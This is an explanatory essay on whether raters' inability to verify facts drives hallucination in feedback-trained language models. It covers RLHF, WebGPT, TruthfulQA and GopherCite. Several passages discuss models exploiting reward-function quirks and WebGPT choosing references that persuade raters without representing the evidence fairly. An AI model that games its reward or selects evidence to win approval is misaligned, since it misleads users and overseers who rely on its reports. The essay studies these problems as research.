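# Search-assisted feedback as a test of whether raters' inability to check facts causes hallucination

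## The rater-limit hypothesis and what would test it

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Companies that make chat assistants such as ChatGPT train such a model further on human feedback. They pay people to judge or compare the model's answers, then adjust the model towards the answers these raters prefer. The resulting model follows instructions far better than the raw one, but it still hallucinates, meaning that it presents false or unsupported statements as fact, often in the same confident tone as its true ones.

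The rater-limit hypothesis is that models trained on feedback hallucinate mainly because their raters could not check facts. A rater who cannot tell a false claim from a true one cannot mark it down, so training does nothing to discourage it. If the hypothesis is right, making facts easier to check should reduce hallucination. Since 2021, researchers have shown raters passages quoted from web pages, given them AI assistants, and replaced them with automated fact-checkers, which use a language model and reference texts to judge whether an answer's claims are true. How well each experiment tests the hypothesis depends on what else changed along with the checking.

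### How training on human feedback works

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described InstructGPT, an OpenAI system whose methods the company reused for ChatGPT eight months later. The researchers started from GPT-3, which had learned only to continue internet text, and hired about 40 contractors.

The contractors first wrote demonstrations, examples of a good answer, for a set of about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Then came comparisons. For each of some 33,000 prompts a rater saw between four and nine answers from the model and ranked them, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs of a better and a worse answer. On these pairs the researchers trained a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward r. Training sets the numbers so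 that the gap between two answers predicts the rater's choice:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A gap of 0 means a coin toss, and a gap of 1 means that the rater picks A about 73% of the time.

The last stage is optimisation. The language model answers about 31,000 prompts that carry no human labels at all, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the language model towards whatever scores well. Formally, it maximises the average of

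r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π(y | x) the probability that the model in training assigns to that answer, and π_ref(y | x) the probability that the demonstration-trained model assigned to it. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting point, and β sets its strength. Without it, as Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, point out, a model can earn a high reward by exploiting quirks of the reward function. There is also a way to use a reward model without any reinforcement learning: best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and returns the one with the highest score.

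Human judgments about facts enter this procedure at two points, the demonstrations and the comparisons. No later stage looks facts up. Each comparison also provides very little information. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on the podcast Talk RL in 2022 that a rater might spend half an hour comparing two answers, but training used only one bit of information from that work, which answer the rater preferred.

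### From "no source of truth" to a testable claim

In its November announcement of ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) acknowledged that the model sometimes writes "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" and gave three reasons why this was hard to fix. First, "during RL [reinforcement learning] training, there's currently no source of truth". Second, training the model to be more cautious makes it decline questions it can answer correctly. Third, training it to imitate demonstrations misleads it, because the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, not what the demonstrator knows.

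Only the first reason concerns the feedback signal, and it is broader than the rater-limit hypothesis. A training run can lack a source of truth because raters can't check facts, because nobody asked them to, or because there is no answer key for the program to score against. The third reason would apply no matter how well raters checked facts.

OpenAI staff had given the narrower version of the hypothesis a year earlier. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) wrote in *WebGPT* that without references a rater faces "a difficult and subjective process of independent research", and that judging accuracy often takes expertise even with a search engine. Schulman made the same point on Talk RL, saying that the questions covered science, history and current events, and that the raters did not necessarily know anything about them.

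Nobody seriously disputes that raters struggle to check facts. The open question is whether this difficulty is the binding constraint, meaning that removing it and changing nothing else would reduce hallucination. A training process can have several flaws at once, and fixing one that isn't the binding constraint doesn't improve the result.

The InstructGPT results fit the hypothesis, but they are also about what one would expect if it were false. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from a supplied text, such as summarising, Ouyang and colleagues found that the InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. Raters could check these answers against the supplied text. But the comparison is with the raw model, so it doesn't separate the effect of the rankings from that of the demonstrations. There is also no matching figure for questions where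 raters would have had to look up the facts.

There is also a theoretical objection that random rating errors need not ruin training, since they tend to cancel over thousands of comparisons. Schulman said that a large noisy dataset can be as good as a smaller clean one, and that consistent biases worried him more. The hypothesis therefore requires raters' errors to lean in one direction, which they probably do. Raters give a falsehood they overlook the same credit as a true statement, and *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers found in the same answers.

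Some of what OpenAI wrote in 2022 is out of date. Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where a program can score the answer unambiguously, according to the RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models*. This provides a source of truth for those subjects, but there is still none for a paragraph about a minor politician's career unless a person or program looks up the claims.

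### What checking costs

The usual figures for the time and cost of human fact-checking come from biographies. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three systems for short biographies of 183 people, excluded the cases where a system declined to answer, and paid freelance fact-checkers to check each claim in the remaining 505 biographies against English Wikipedia. Tian and colleagues report that this took about 9 minutes per biography and cost about $2,000 in total, which is consistent with the $4 per answer in the original study.

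The conditions made checking easier. Every subject had a Wikipedia page, a language model had already split the text into single claims, and the workers had passed a two-hour qualification test. But the average answer contained 26 to 41 claims, depending on the system, so nine minutes per answer left only about 13 to 21 seconds for each claim. The freelancers in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) worked faster and for less pay, spending 3 to 5 minutes on a paragraph of about 21 claims for $2. Pairs of them agreed on 74% to 85% of labels, compared with 88% to 96% in the earlier study.

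InstructGPT's training used 33,000 ranked prompts with four to nine answers each, or between 132,000 and 297,000 answers. At $4 and nine minutes per answer, checking them all would cost roughly $0.5 million to $1.2 million and take 20,000 to 45,000 hours, or ten to twenty-two years of full-time work for one person. This estimate is crude, since many of the prompts asked for stories or brainstorming, which contain little to check, while others would have been much harder to check than a biography. A large company could afford this, but Ouyang and colleagues report that most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each to save money, so it is easy to see why the project did not include such checks by default.

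The paid fact-checkers established whether the evidence in front of them supported a claim, which is slightly weaker than establishing that it is true. When Min and colleagues searched the whole web for 30 unsupported claims about obscure people, they found support elsewhere for 3 of them.

### Rival explanations

In a talk reported by The Decoder, Schulman described two kinds of hallucination. In one, the model continues a pattern without expressing doubt or questioning a false premise. In the other, it guesses wrong. Either kind could have several causes, four of which are alternatives to the rater-limit hypothesis.

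The model may hallucinate because it lacks the relevant knowledge. Tian and colleagues note that pre-training rewards a model for spreading probability over many possible continuations, some of them wrong. Ranking its answers will not teach it where an obscure cellist was born. In his talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Santosh Vempala argues that a model that cannot separate valid statements from invalid ones will hallucinate unless it says "I don't know". If the model lacks the knowledge, better checking by raters could at most teach it to say so.

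The demonstrations may have taught the model to present guesses as facts. Leo Gao argued in 2021, in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, that a model imitating a better-informed person has to guess the information it lacks and then act with that person's confidence. Gao thought a suitable reward could correct this, which would mean that the behavior starts with the demonstrations and persists because the feedback is weak.

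Raters may notice errors but penalise them too little. Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers mark specific faults in 900 answers and a different group score overall quality, then estimated how far each fault lowered the score. Refusing to answer lowered it the most, and a factual error lowered it much less. But because different people marked the errors and gave the scores, the scorers may have seen the errors and given them little weight, or they may have missed them, which would support the rater-limit hypothesis. InstructGPT's training procedure suggests the first explanation, since Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness during training and reversed the order only for the final evaluation.

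Scoring may also reward guessing. If a blank answer earns nothing and a correct guess earns a point, a model trained to maximize its score should always guess.

### A toy calculation

A small piece of arithmetic shows how these explanations fit together. The numbers are an illustration and come from no experiment.

Suppose a model is writing an answer and could add one more detail, which is right with probability q. If the detail is wrong, the rater catches the error with probability d. A detail that passes, whether because it is true or because nobody caught it, earns 1 point. A caught error costs 4. Leaving the detail out earns 0. The chance of a caught error is d(1 − q), so the expected payoff from stating the detail is

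[1 − d(1 − q)] − 4d(1 − q) = 1 − 5d(1 − q).

With d = 0.2 this is 1 − (1 − q), which is just q, so the model gains by stating any detail that has any chance of being right. With d = 0.8 it is 1 − 4(1 − q), which is positive only when q is above 0.75. In the most favourable form of the rater-limit hypothesis, then, a model that learns to maximise its payoff would go from stating nearly everything to stating only what it is fairly sure of, solely because the rater catches four errors in five instead of one in five.

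For a general penalty c, the payoff is 1 − (1 + c)d(1 − q), so the detail is worth stating when q exceeds 1 − 1/[(1 + c)d]. The table gives that threshold, with 0 where the detail is always worth stating.

| Share of errors caught (d) | Penalty 0 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

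The most important column is the one for a penalty of 0, where a caught error only fails to earn its point. With that penalty, omitting a claim never scores higher than including it, even if the rater catches every error. The effects of catching errors and punishing them multiply, so too little of one can cancel out a lot of the other. With a penalty of 1, doubling the catch rate from 0.2 to 0.4 has no effect, and an experimenter who stopped there would wrongly conclude that checking was irrelevant.

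The same product means that a harsher penalty can substitute for better checking. A penalty of 19 with d = 0.2 gives the same threshold, 0.75, as a penalty of 4 with d = 0.8. In practice, a harsher penalty would be a poor substitute because raters also flag true statements by mistake, and those statements would be severely penalized too. This is one way the over-caution in OpenAI's second reason can arise.

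Each rival explanation changes a different part of the calculation. If raters care little about errors, c is small. If scoring rewards guessing, leaving the detail out earns less than 0 relative to the alternatives, and the threshold falls. If demonstrations cause hallucination, the model is copying a style of answer and has not yet responded to payoffs. Missing knowledge is harder to fit in, because the calculation assumes that the model has some sense of q. A model that cannot tell details with a 90% chance of being right from those with a 30% chance cannot apply the threshold, and raising d will make it drop good details along with bad. Tian and colleagues cite evidence that models do have usable signs of their own uncertainty, at least on simple questions, so better feedback could still work.

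### Four conditions for a clean test

An experiment that isolates d would compare two trained models. Both must start from the same model, with the same pre-training and demonstrations, and then be trained with the same number of comparisons and the same amount of optimisation against the reward. The starting model matters because size alone makes a visible difference to factual precision, the share of an answer's checkable claims that the fact-checker finds supported. Min and colleagues found that factual precision rose steadily from the smallest to the largest model in the Alpaca family of open models.

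Both models must also have the same access to search when they answer. A model that can read a web page before replying would probably make fewer errors even if its raters still couldn't check facts. Of the three systems in the biography study, PerplexityAI, which searches the web, had a factual precision of 71.5%, against 58.3% for ChatGPT and 42.5% for InstructGPT, neither of which could search. These systems differ in too many other ways to attribute the whole gap to search. Similarly, if a study gives the model a browser and shows its raters the resulting quotations, the whole improvement can't be attributed to the raters' ability to check facts. The simplest design is closed-book, where both models answer from what they learned in training and only the judge sees the evidence.

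The feedback should differ only in the judge's ability to check facts. Ideally, the same raters would compare the same answers under the same instructions, with evidence in one arm and without it in the other. But raters who receive sources are usually also told to care about them, which raises the penalty c along with the catch rate d. Replacing raters with an automated fact-checker changes even more, because the program typically scores only factual support, while a person also weighs clarity, tone and usefulness. If hallucination then falls, the new judge may have caught more errors or may just have penalized them more heavily.

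Finally, the judge used in training must not also be the one that measures truth at the end, because optimisation finds whatever a judge rewards, including its mistakes. Nathan Lambert's course slides on human feedback explain that optimising a learned reward usually improves the real objective early in training and then makes it worse. If the same fact-checker supplies both the training signal and the final score, the score can keep rising after accuracy has stopped improving. Independent tests have limits too. Nakano and colleagues had people grade their system's answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, because the answers differed too much from those the test's automatic metric suits. The evaluation should also count how often each model abstains and how many supported claims each answer contains, because a model can raise its factual precision just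 by saying less. At $4 an answer, human fact-checkers could check 250 biographies from each of the two models for about $2,000, which is affordable for a final evaluation even though professional checking is too expensive to use in training.

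## WebGPT, whose raters judged answers against quoted web pages

WebGPT, which OpenAI announced in December 2021, is a version of GPT-3 that searches the web, copies passages and writes an answer citing them. OpenAI added the citations largely so that raters could check each claim against a source. WebGPT was more truthful than GPT-3, but it is hard to tell whether this was because the raters' task was easier, since the model had also gained a search engine.

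### A browser made of text

GPT-3 works only with text, so Nakano and colleagues built a browser with no images or buttons. At each step the model receives a written summary containing the question, the part of the current page around the cursor and a record of its past actions. It replies with a single command, such as to search Bing, follow a link, find a phrase on the page, scroll or go back. The model has no memory of earlier steps beyond what the summary contains.

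The model can also issue a command to quote a passage, and the program then saves the extract with the page's title and domain name. Browsing ends when the model issues a command to stop, or reaches its limit on actions (100 in the main evaluations) or on the total length of quoted text. The model then receives the question and the saved passages and writes its answer, but only if it has saved at least one passage.

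Nearly all the questions came from ELI5, a dataset of posts from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for simple explanations of many subjects. The program removed Reddit and Quora from the search results so that the model could not copy answers from those sites.

GPT-3 initially could not use the browser's commands, so contractors demonstrated them by answering questions in a graphical version of the browser, which took about 15 minutes per question. The researchers collected 6,209 demonstrations and trained GPT-3 to imitate them, holding out a small share for validation. They then collected 21,548 comparisons between two answers to the same question, each with its own quoted passages. They used about 16,000 of these to train the reward models and the rest for evaluation. The reward models received the passages along with the answer, so they could in principle learn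 to check the answer against the passages.

In the best system, the largest model (175 billion parameters) browsed and answered each question 64 times, and the reward model picked the highest-scoring answer. Raters preferred this best-of-64 system 68% of the time to the same model without the reward model, trained only to imitate demonstrations. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model was preferred only 58% of the time, and combining the two methods added little to best-of-64 alone. One explanation from Nakano's team is that web browsing is unpredictable, and 64 attempts let the system visit many more sites and judge what it found with hindsight. Some of the gain from best-of-64 may therefore come from searching more, which doesn't depend on how well raters check facts.

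### How raters compared two answers

The rating procedure had seven steps:

1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or the model should not answer it.
2. Read the first answer and its references.
3. Rate the trustworthiness of each reference that the answer relies on.
4. Mark every claim in the answer for how well it is supported and how relevant it is to the question.
5. Do the same for the second answer.
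6. Say which answer does better on several separate points: unsupported information, irrelevant information, the usefulness of the information at each level of support, and coherence.
7. Weigh everything up and say which answer is more useful overall.

A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. Nakano and colleagues deliberately did not ask raters to research claims themselves. For the final rating, they told raters to give the most weight to whether an answer contained unsupported information, then to whether it answered the core question, and less weight to extra helpful information, coherence and irrelevant material.

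This ordering matters for the rater-limit hypothesis because WebGPT's raters differed from InstructGPT's in two ways. They had evidence in front of them, and they were told to treat missing support as the worst fault, whereas InstructGPT's raters were told to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness during training. In the toy calculation, the quotations raised d, the share of errors that raters catch, while the instructions raised c, the penalty for a caught error. Even if all of WebGPT's improvement came from its raters, either change could explain it.

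WebGPT had 56 raters, most with at least an undergraduate degree, and the five most active provided about half of the data. Each comparison took about 10 minutes, or five minutes per answer, and the whole set took roughly 3,600 hours. Fact-checkers in the study by Min and colleagues spent nine minutes on each biography, but WebGPT's raters did not have to find the evidence.

It is unclear how often raters used the full procedure. For most of the project, they had to complete every step in only 10% of comparisons and could skip everything except the final rating in the rest. Towards the end, the researchers also required ratings for unsupported information and coherence in every comparison.

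Training used only the final overall preference, and the researchers merged "much better" with "better". They also tried having the reward model predict some of the other ratings, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy.

Raters agreed with one another 73% of the time and with the researchers 74% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one person called a tie and the other preferred one answer. Random choices would give roughly 50%. Nakano and colleagues' claim that references improve agreement is plausible, but they published no agreement rate for raters without references. Agreement on overall usefulness is also weak evidence of how many false claims the raters caught.

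Dunn (2024), in *Improving Human Evaluation of Factual Accuracy in Language Models*, called WebGPT's human evaluation procedure by far the most detailed he had found. But when he worked through it himself, he ran into many ambiguous cases and some misleading final verdicts. He particularly doubted the allowance for common knowledge, since people differ widely in what they consider common knowledge and are often wrong about it.

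### What the raters preferred

On new ELI5 questions, raters following the same procedure preferred the model's best-of-64 answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. Imitation alone would not be expected to exceed 50%, so the feedback probably improved the answers. But OpenAI described the two sets of answers as having "a similar level of factual accuracy", which suggests that raters preferred the model's answers for other reasons.

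Feedback could still have improved the model's accuracy from a lower starting point. If preferences follow the formula used to train reward models, the 68% and 56% results together imply that raters would have preferred the demonstrators' answers to the imitation-only model's about 63% of the time. This inference is rough because it combines two different comparisons, but it is consistent with the imitation-only model having been less accurate than the demonstrators. An accuracy score for that model would help to show whether it was, but the published results give only preferences.

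In the other comparison, raters preferred WebGPT's answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. For this test, the researchers removed WebGPT's references and hired new raters. Their brief instructions included using a search engine to check any claim that wasn't obvious. This was the only part of the project where raters worked without quoted evidence, but they were evaluating a finished model, and their judgments did not train it.

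Nakano and colleagues put less weight on the Reddit result than on the comparison with demonstrators, because facts are harder to check without references and WebGPT's style differs enough from Reddit's that raters could tell the answers apart. Some Reddit answers also relied on links that raters were told not to open. And people who post on the forum want original, simplified explanations, which WebGPT's training did not reward.

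### TruthfulQA and two kinds of falsehood

Preferring an answer does not establish that the answer is more truthful. The project's main evidence on truth comes from TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and conspiracy theories (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). The researchers wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model replied that you will have seven years of bad luck. The researchers produced 437 of the questions by trying candidates on that model and discarding those it consistently answered correctly. They wrote the other 380 without trying them on the model.

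An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false. "I have no comment" is therefore truthful, and a model could score 100% by always giving that answer. Graders therefore also record whether each answer is informative, meaning it reduces the uncertainty raised by the question. The share of answers that are both truthful and informative is the more useful score.

| Who answered | True | True and informative |
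|---|---|---|
| A person with internet access | 94% | 87% |
| WebGPT, best-of-64 | 75% | 54% |
| GPT-3, with a prompt encouraging truthfulness | 58% | 21% |
| GPT-3, with a standard prompt | 20% | 18% |

GPT-3 reached 58% in large part by declining to answer. With that prompt, it answered "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions, whereas WebGPT almost always tried to answer, so WebGPT's advantage did not come from abstaining. The comparison has a small flaw. The researchers cut WebGPT's answers to 50 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), which accidentally left about 3% of answers across the three WebGPT models empty, and these counted as truthful.

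How much this shows about hallucination depends on which kind of falsehood the test contains. Lin's team call a false answer imitative if the training text makes it likely, as with a popular superstition. The model has learned its training data well and repeats an error in it. A non-imitative falsehood comes from not learning the data well enough. For example, GPT-3 answered 14,812 when asked for 1241 × 123, which is 152,643.

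If this distinction holds, larger models should make fewer non-imitative errors but more imitative ones, because they learn their training text better. Lin and colleagues' results largely fit this prediction. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. They then changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and the larger models did better on these. This makes it unlikely that odd phrasing caused most of the failures, although the questions could still exploit subtler weaknesses.

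Invented details about an obscure person are mostly non-imitative falsehoods, since no text contains them. Nakano and colleagues use "hallucination" mainly for falsehoods of this kind. They concluded from TruthfulQA that WebGPT produces fewer imitative falsehoods than GPT-3, and they suspected from the ELI5 results that it also produces fewer non-imitative ones. They did not test the second claim directly, because labelers found subtle hallucinations hard to spot. Instead, they relied on earlier research showing that retrieval reduces hallucination, and on WebGPT being about as factually accurate as the demonstrators.

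That admission fits the premise of the rater-limit hypothesis well, since even trained, educated raters struggled to find this kind of error. The admission also means that the project never measured the outcome the hypothesis is mainly about. Nakano's team observed that WebGPT's remaining non-imitative errors tend to be mistakes in paraphrasing or combining sources rather than wild inventions. A rater could in principle catch such mistakes by reading the quotation closely.

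TruthfulQA is still relevant to raters, because a person who believes a superstition will probably reward a model for repeating it. Evidence might correct the rater as well as the model. But the test consists of short general-knowledge questions, and Lin and colleagues caution that doing well on it does not show that a model will be truthful in specialised fields or long answers.

### Search and evidence changed together

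None of WebGPT's comparisons meets all four conditions for a clean test.

| Comparison | Result | Which had search | Which had rater feedback | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT against GPT-3 on TruthfulQA | 54% against 21% | WebGPT | WebGPT | True and informative answers |
| Best-of-64 against the imitation-only model | Preferred 68% of the time | Both | Best-of-64 | Raters' preference |
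| GPT-3 with and without the imitation-only model's answers, on trivia | 69.5% against 58.7% | The version with those answers | Neither | Correct answers |

In the TruthfulQA comparison, graders judged truth against reference answers, separately from the preferences used in training. But GPT-3 had no browser, demonstrations or feedback, so the gap between it and WebGPT reflects everything that OpenAI added. Nakano and colleagues offered two reasons for the improvement. Bing filters out some unreliable sites, and OpenAI instructed people to prefer reliable sources. Only the second reason involves raters, and it concerns what they valued in a source more than their ability to check facts.

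The comparison between best-of-64 and the imitation-only model is better in one respect, because both could search. It shows that feedback from raters with references made answers more appealing to similar raters. However, it doesn't independently measure truth, and best-of-64 had 64 chances to find good pages, while the other model had one. No version was trained on feedback from raters without references, so the 68% reflects the effect of having feedback at all, and feedback without the quotations might have done nearly as well.

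Search raised accuracy on trivia questions by about 11 percentage points without any rater comparisons. The researchers trained GPT-3 to extract short answers from the imitation-only model's output, and compared it with GPT-3 trained to answer the same kind of question unaided. On items where neither the question nor the answer overlapped with the dataset's training set, accuracy rose from 39.0% to 52.4%. Trivia is a favourable case for search, because the answer is often a name or date that someone has put online.

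InstructGPT provides a rough comparison, since its training used human feedback without search or quotations. Ouyang and colleagues found that the feedback-trained models showed small but significant improvements over GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, except for the smallest InstructGPT model, which did slightly worse. When they told the models to say "I have no comment" if unsure, the feedback-trained ones were also better at choosing that reply over a confident falsehood. So ordinary feedback seems to reduce falsehoods somewhat, even when raters have no evidence to hand.

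In a later comparison of newer models on TruthfulQA, Lin and colleagues found that WebGPT did best, ahead of InstructGPT. The references may not explain the difference, because the two systems also differ in search, in the questions used for training, in the raters' instructions and in the number of attempts at each answer. Many things besides better-informed raters can affect TruthfulQA scores. An Anthropic model, for example, also improved on GPT-3's score, and its distinguishing feature was a prompt encouraging honesty that its developers had trained into it.

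OpenAI had most of the material for a stronger test. A second group of raters could have compared the same pairs of answers with the quotations hidden and the instructions otherwise unchanged. The researchers could then have trained a second reward model on those choices, given both models the same material, and used each to pick from the same 64 answers. Search would have been identical, and outside fact-checkers could have counted the errors in the two sets of chosen answers. At 10 minutes each, another 16,000 comparisons would have taken about 2,700 hours, which is expensive but well within the scale of the project.

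Such a test would have shown whether raters' inability to check facts causes hallucination in at least one kind of system, a model that can search. The result might not apply to a closed-book model, which mostly makes its mistakes from memory. Evidence might help raters catch more or fewer of those mistakes than of WebGPT's paraphrasing errors.

### Cherry-picked references

Letting the model choose the evidence that raters see creates a further problem. Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure rewards a model for selecting references that raters will find convincing, even if these don't represent the evidence fairly. A rater who sees only a passage in favour of a claim can't know about the passages against it, and so can follow the instructions exactly and still reward a falsehood.

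WebGPT sometimes relied on poor sources. Its answer to a question about whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish was that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought". Nakano's team attribute such failures to training on ELI5 questions, which differ from those in TruthfulQA, and propose training on deliberately difficult questions.

They also ran a small experiment on whether the wording of a question affects the accuracy of the model's answers. They took ten conspiracy theories and ten common misconceptions, and wrote a sceptical, a neutral and an affirming question about each. For the moon landing, the neutral question was when it happened, and the affirming one was why the government faked it. Affirming questions tended to produce inaccurate answers more often, although the researchers considered the sample too small for a firm conclusion. The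 models still rejected the false beliefs more often than they endorsed them, and this tendency was stronger in larger models. The effect of affirming questions is weak evidence of cherry-picking, since a model could accept a false premise without selecting sources to please anyone. OpenAI was more confident in its prediction that a sufficiently capable model would pick sources for their persuasive effect.

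Dunn tested how far stricter rules could help. He wrote false claims and looked for sources that a careful rater might accept as supporting them. His strictest procedure required several reputable sources, plus another that the rater found independently. The claim "Scientists have conclusively shown the existence of precognition" still passed. (Precognition is supposed paranormal knowledge of future events.) The sources that directly or indirectly supported it included an entry in the *Encyclopedia Britannica*, a CBC news article and two books by academics at respectable institutions. Searching for "precognition" didn't help much, because believers use the term more than sceptics do and their work fills the results.

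Dunn chose an unusually awkward example and counted a source as supportive whenever someone could reasonably read it that way. Most of a chatbot's errors have far less apparent support. But the example shows that a rater can approve a false claim even after carefully checking it against real, reputable pages.

Nakano's team propose debate as the remedy, in which developers train models to find evidence for and against a claim. If one model cites an article that supports the claim, its opponent can cite the failed replications. Dunn describes a fuller version, in which one copy of a model gives an answer and a second points to the weakest step in the argument. The first explains that step, the second attacks the weakest part of the explanation, and so on until the remaining claim is simple enough for a person to judge.

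There is some evidence that people judge facts better when they see a challenge to an existing judgment. In the fact-checking project in the University of Washington's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, experts who labelled claims in a single pass were unreliable. They did much better as auditors, comparing a challenger's new evidence with the original reasons for a label. Over four rounds of audits, accuracy on a hidden test set rose from 60.8% to 90.9%. Ordinary raters making a ten-minute comparison might gain much less than these experts, who revised a benchmark over several rounds.

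Debate also still ends with a human verdict. Dunn regards the precognition example as a reason to doubt the method, because a careful judge can misjudge even a claim simple enough to end a debate. This seems a little too pessimistic. He applied the procedures himself to examples he had designed to make them fail, with no opponent pointing out the weaknesses in the sources, so his tests could not show whether a good opponent would have changed the verdict.

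### Hilton's case for truthful models

Jacob Hilton, one of the leaders of the WebGPT project, explained the longer-term reasons for it in January 2022, in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human-level abilities or better.) He argued that making language models (LMs) truthful would be good practice for the harder problem of making much more capable systems do what people intend.

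Hilton's target was "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this. The definition covers guesses that the model could have recognised as guesses, which better feedback might discourage, but not errors that come purely from missing knowledge. It is often hard to tell what a model could have known, and Hilton was content to work on falsehoods that were plausibly negligent.

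Hilton proposed that in ordinary use 99.9% of a model's unhedged claims should be free of negligent falsehood. He also wanted 90% of AI researchers with no special knowledge of the system to be unable to elicit such a falsehood in ten exchanges. For biographies of 26 to 41 unhedged claims each, the first target would still allow one negligent falsehood in every 24 to 38 biographies. He thought future models could reach both targets by combining WebGPT's methods with some form of debate and adversarial training, which means searching for questions that make the model fail and training on them.

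Hilton expected that optimising for human judgments would "probably go pretty far" towards truthful models in the short term. But he saw signs of the approach breaking down with WebGPT, and thought raters would eventually need AI assistance, such as model-written critiques. This view is more moderate than the rater-limit hypothesis, since it implies that raters' limits matter more as models improve and may not have been the main obstacle in 2021. He also noted that retrieval made it possible to evaluate WebGPT's answers with references. This explains why OpenAI introduced search and evidence together, but does not help separate their effects.

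One reader replied that researchers might use obvious methods to get honest answers to more than 90% of ordinary questions and then dismiss the rest, as if 98% honest answers meant the alignment problem was 98% solved. The hard cases would be the ones unlike anything in training. Hilton agreed that researchers could make this mistake and said the value of the work might depend on avoiding it. WebGPT's results give some support to this worry, since it matched its demonstrators' accuracy on familiar ELI5 questions but fell well short of human performance on TruthfulQA.

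Another reply recommended that models estimate their uncertainty from how much opinions vary in the training data, and use the estimate to decide whether to state a claim, qualify it or ask the user a question. This might work for contested subjects, but it would probably fail on many of the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, where the training text may repeat the same false belief with little disagreement. A third commenter thought that techniques for making weak models truthful might stop working on more intelligent ones, much as children eventually stop believing in Santa Claus.

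## GopherCite, whose raters judged verbatim quotes

In March 2022, three months after OpenAI announced WebGPT, DeepMind published GopherCite, which gave raters even less to check. It answers a question with a short claim and one passage copied word for word from a web page, and the rater decides whether the passage supports the claim. DeepMind also measured the effect of training on these judgments with the search step unchanged, so the results are easier to interpret than most of WebGPT's.

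*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) started from Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model. In an example from DeepMind's announcement, *GopherCite* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), Gopher was asked how many times Lake Placid has hosted the Winter Olympics. It listed 1932, 1936 and 1980, but had made up the 1936 games. GopherCite answered "two" and quoted a Wikipedia sentence with the two real dates.

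The project also had a longer-term purpose, which Geoffrey Irving, one of its supervisors, explained in an interview with Filan (2022), *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*. A debate between AI systems has to end in facts that a human judge can check, and the facts everyone already knows cover too few subjects. Verified quotes would give debaters many more checkable facts to end on.

### A claim, a title and a quote

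GopherCite does not browse. A program sends the user's question to Google Search, fetches up to ten of the resulting pages and gives their text to the model. The model then writes its answer in a fixed format, with the claim in angle brackets, the page title in round brackets and the quote in square brackets, and percent signs marking where each part starts and stops. Because it writes from left to right, the probability of a whole answer splits in two:

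P(claim, evidence | question, pages) = P(claim | question, pages) × P(evidence | claim, question, pages).

GopherCite makes a claim first and then finds a quote to go with it. Menick and colleagues did not try to ensure that the claim was based on the quote.

The researchers used constrained sampling to ensure that each quote was real. A language model normally chooses each word or part of a word from its whole vocabulary, which for Gopher has 32,000 entries. Once GopherCite opens a quote, a program allows only entries that continue a passage from the retrieved pages. The model can still choose any entry when writing the claim. The first version of this program was incomplete, so the researchers also penalised misquotation during reinforcement learning. Even without constrained sampling, the model quoted perfectly about 75% of the time after its first round of training.

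This mechanically prevents one kind of hallucination, the invented source. The claim can still misrepresent the quote, and only the raters' judgments discourage that.

OpenAI had paid people to demonstrate how to use its browser. DeepMind instead showed Gopher a few examples of the format, had it generate tens of thousands of answers, and asked raters which were good. DeepMind then trained Gopher to imitate about 5,000 of the good ones. This supervised model is the baseline for the later comparisons. It already reflects raters' judgments, because they approved every answer it learned from.

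### Plausible and supported

After that first stage, raters mostly compared pairs of answers. For each answer they decided two things:

- Is it plausible, meaning a reasonable and relevant reply to the question?
- Is it supported, meaning that the quote is enough to convince the rater that the whole answer is true?

Raters judged plausibility and support separately, so an answer could pass one test and fail the other. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite answered that they are the only fruit that does, and supported this with a quote from a page. Raters marked the answer as supported but not plausible, because it doesn't explain why. When asked for the day the pubs ran dry in the poem "9-3", GopherCite gave a date in March 1977 but quoted lyrics that contain no date. Raters marked this answer as plausible but unsupported.

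DeepMind told raters not to use a search engine and to assume that Wikipedia is always correct. It also hid the page's address, so that they would judge the quote by itself. Raters who happened to know that an answer was false were to mark it as unsupported. If one answer passed both tests and the other did not, raters were to prefer the one that passed. Otherwise they could favour whichever was more helpful, shorter or more fluent.

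As with WebGPT, the raters' evidence and priorities changed together, which raises both the catch rate and the penalty in the toy calculation.

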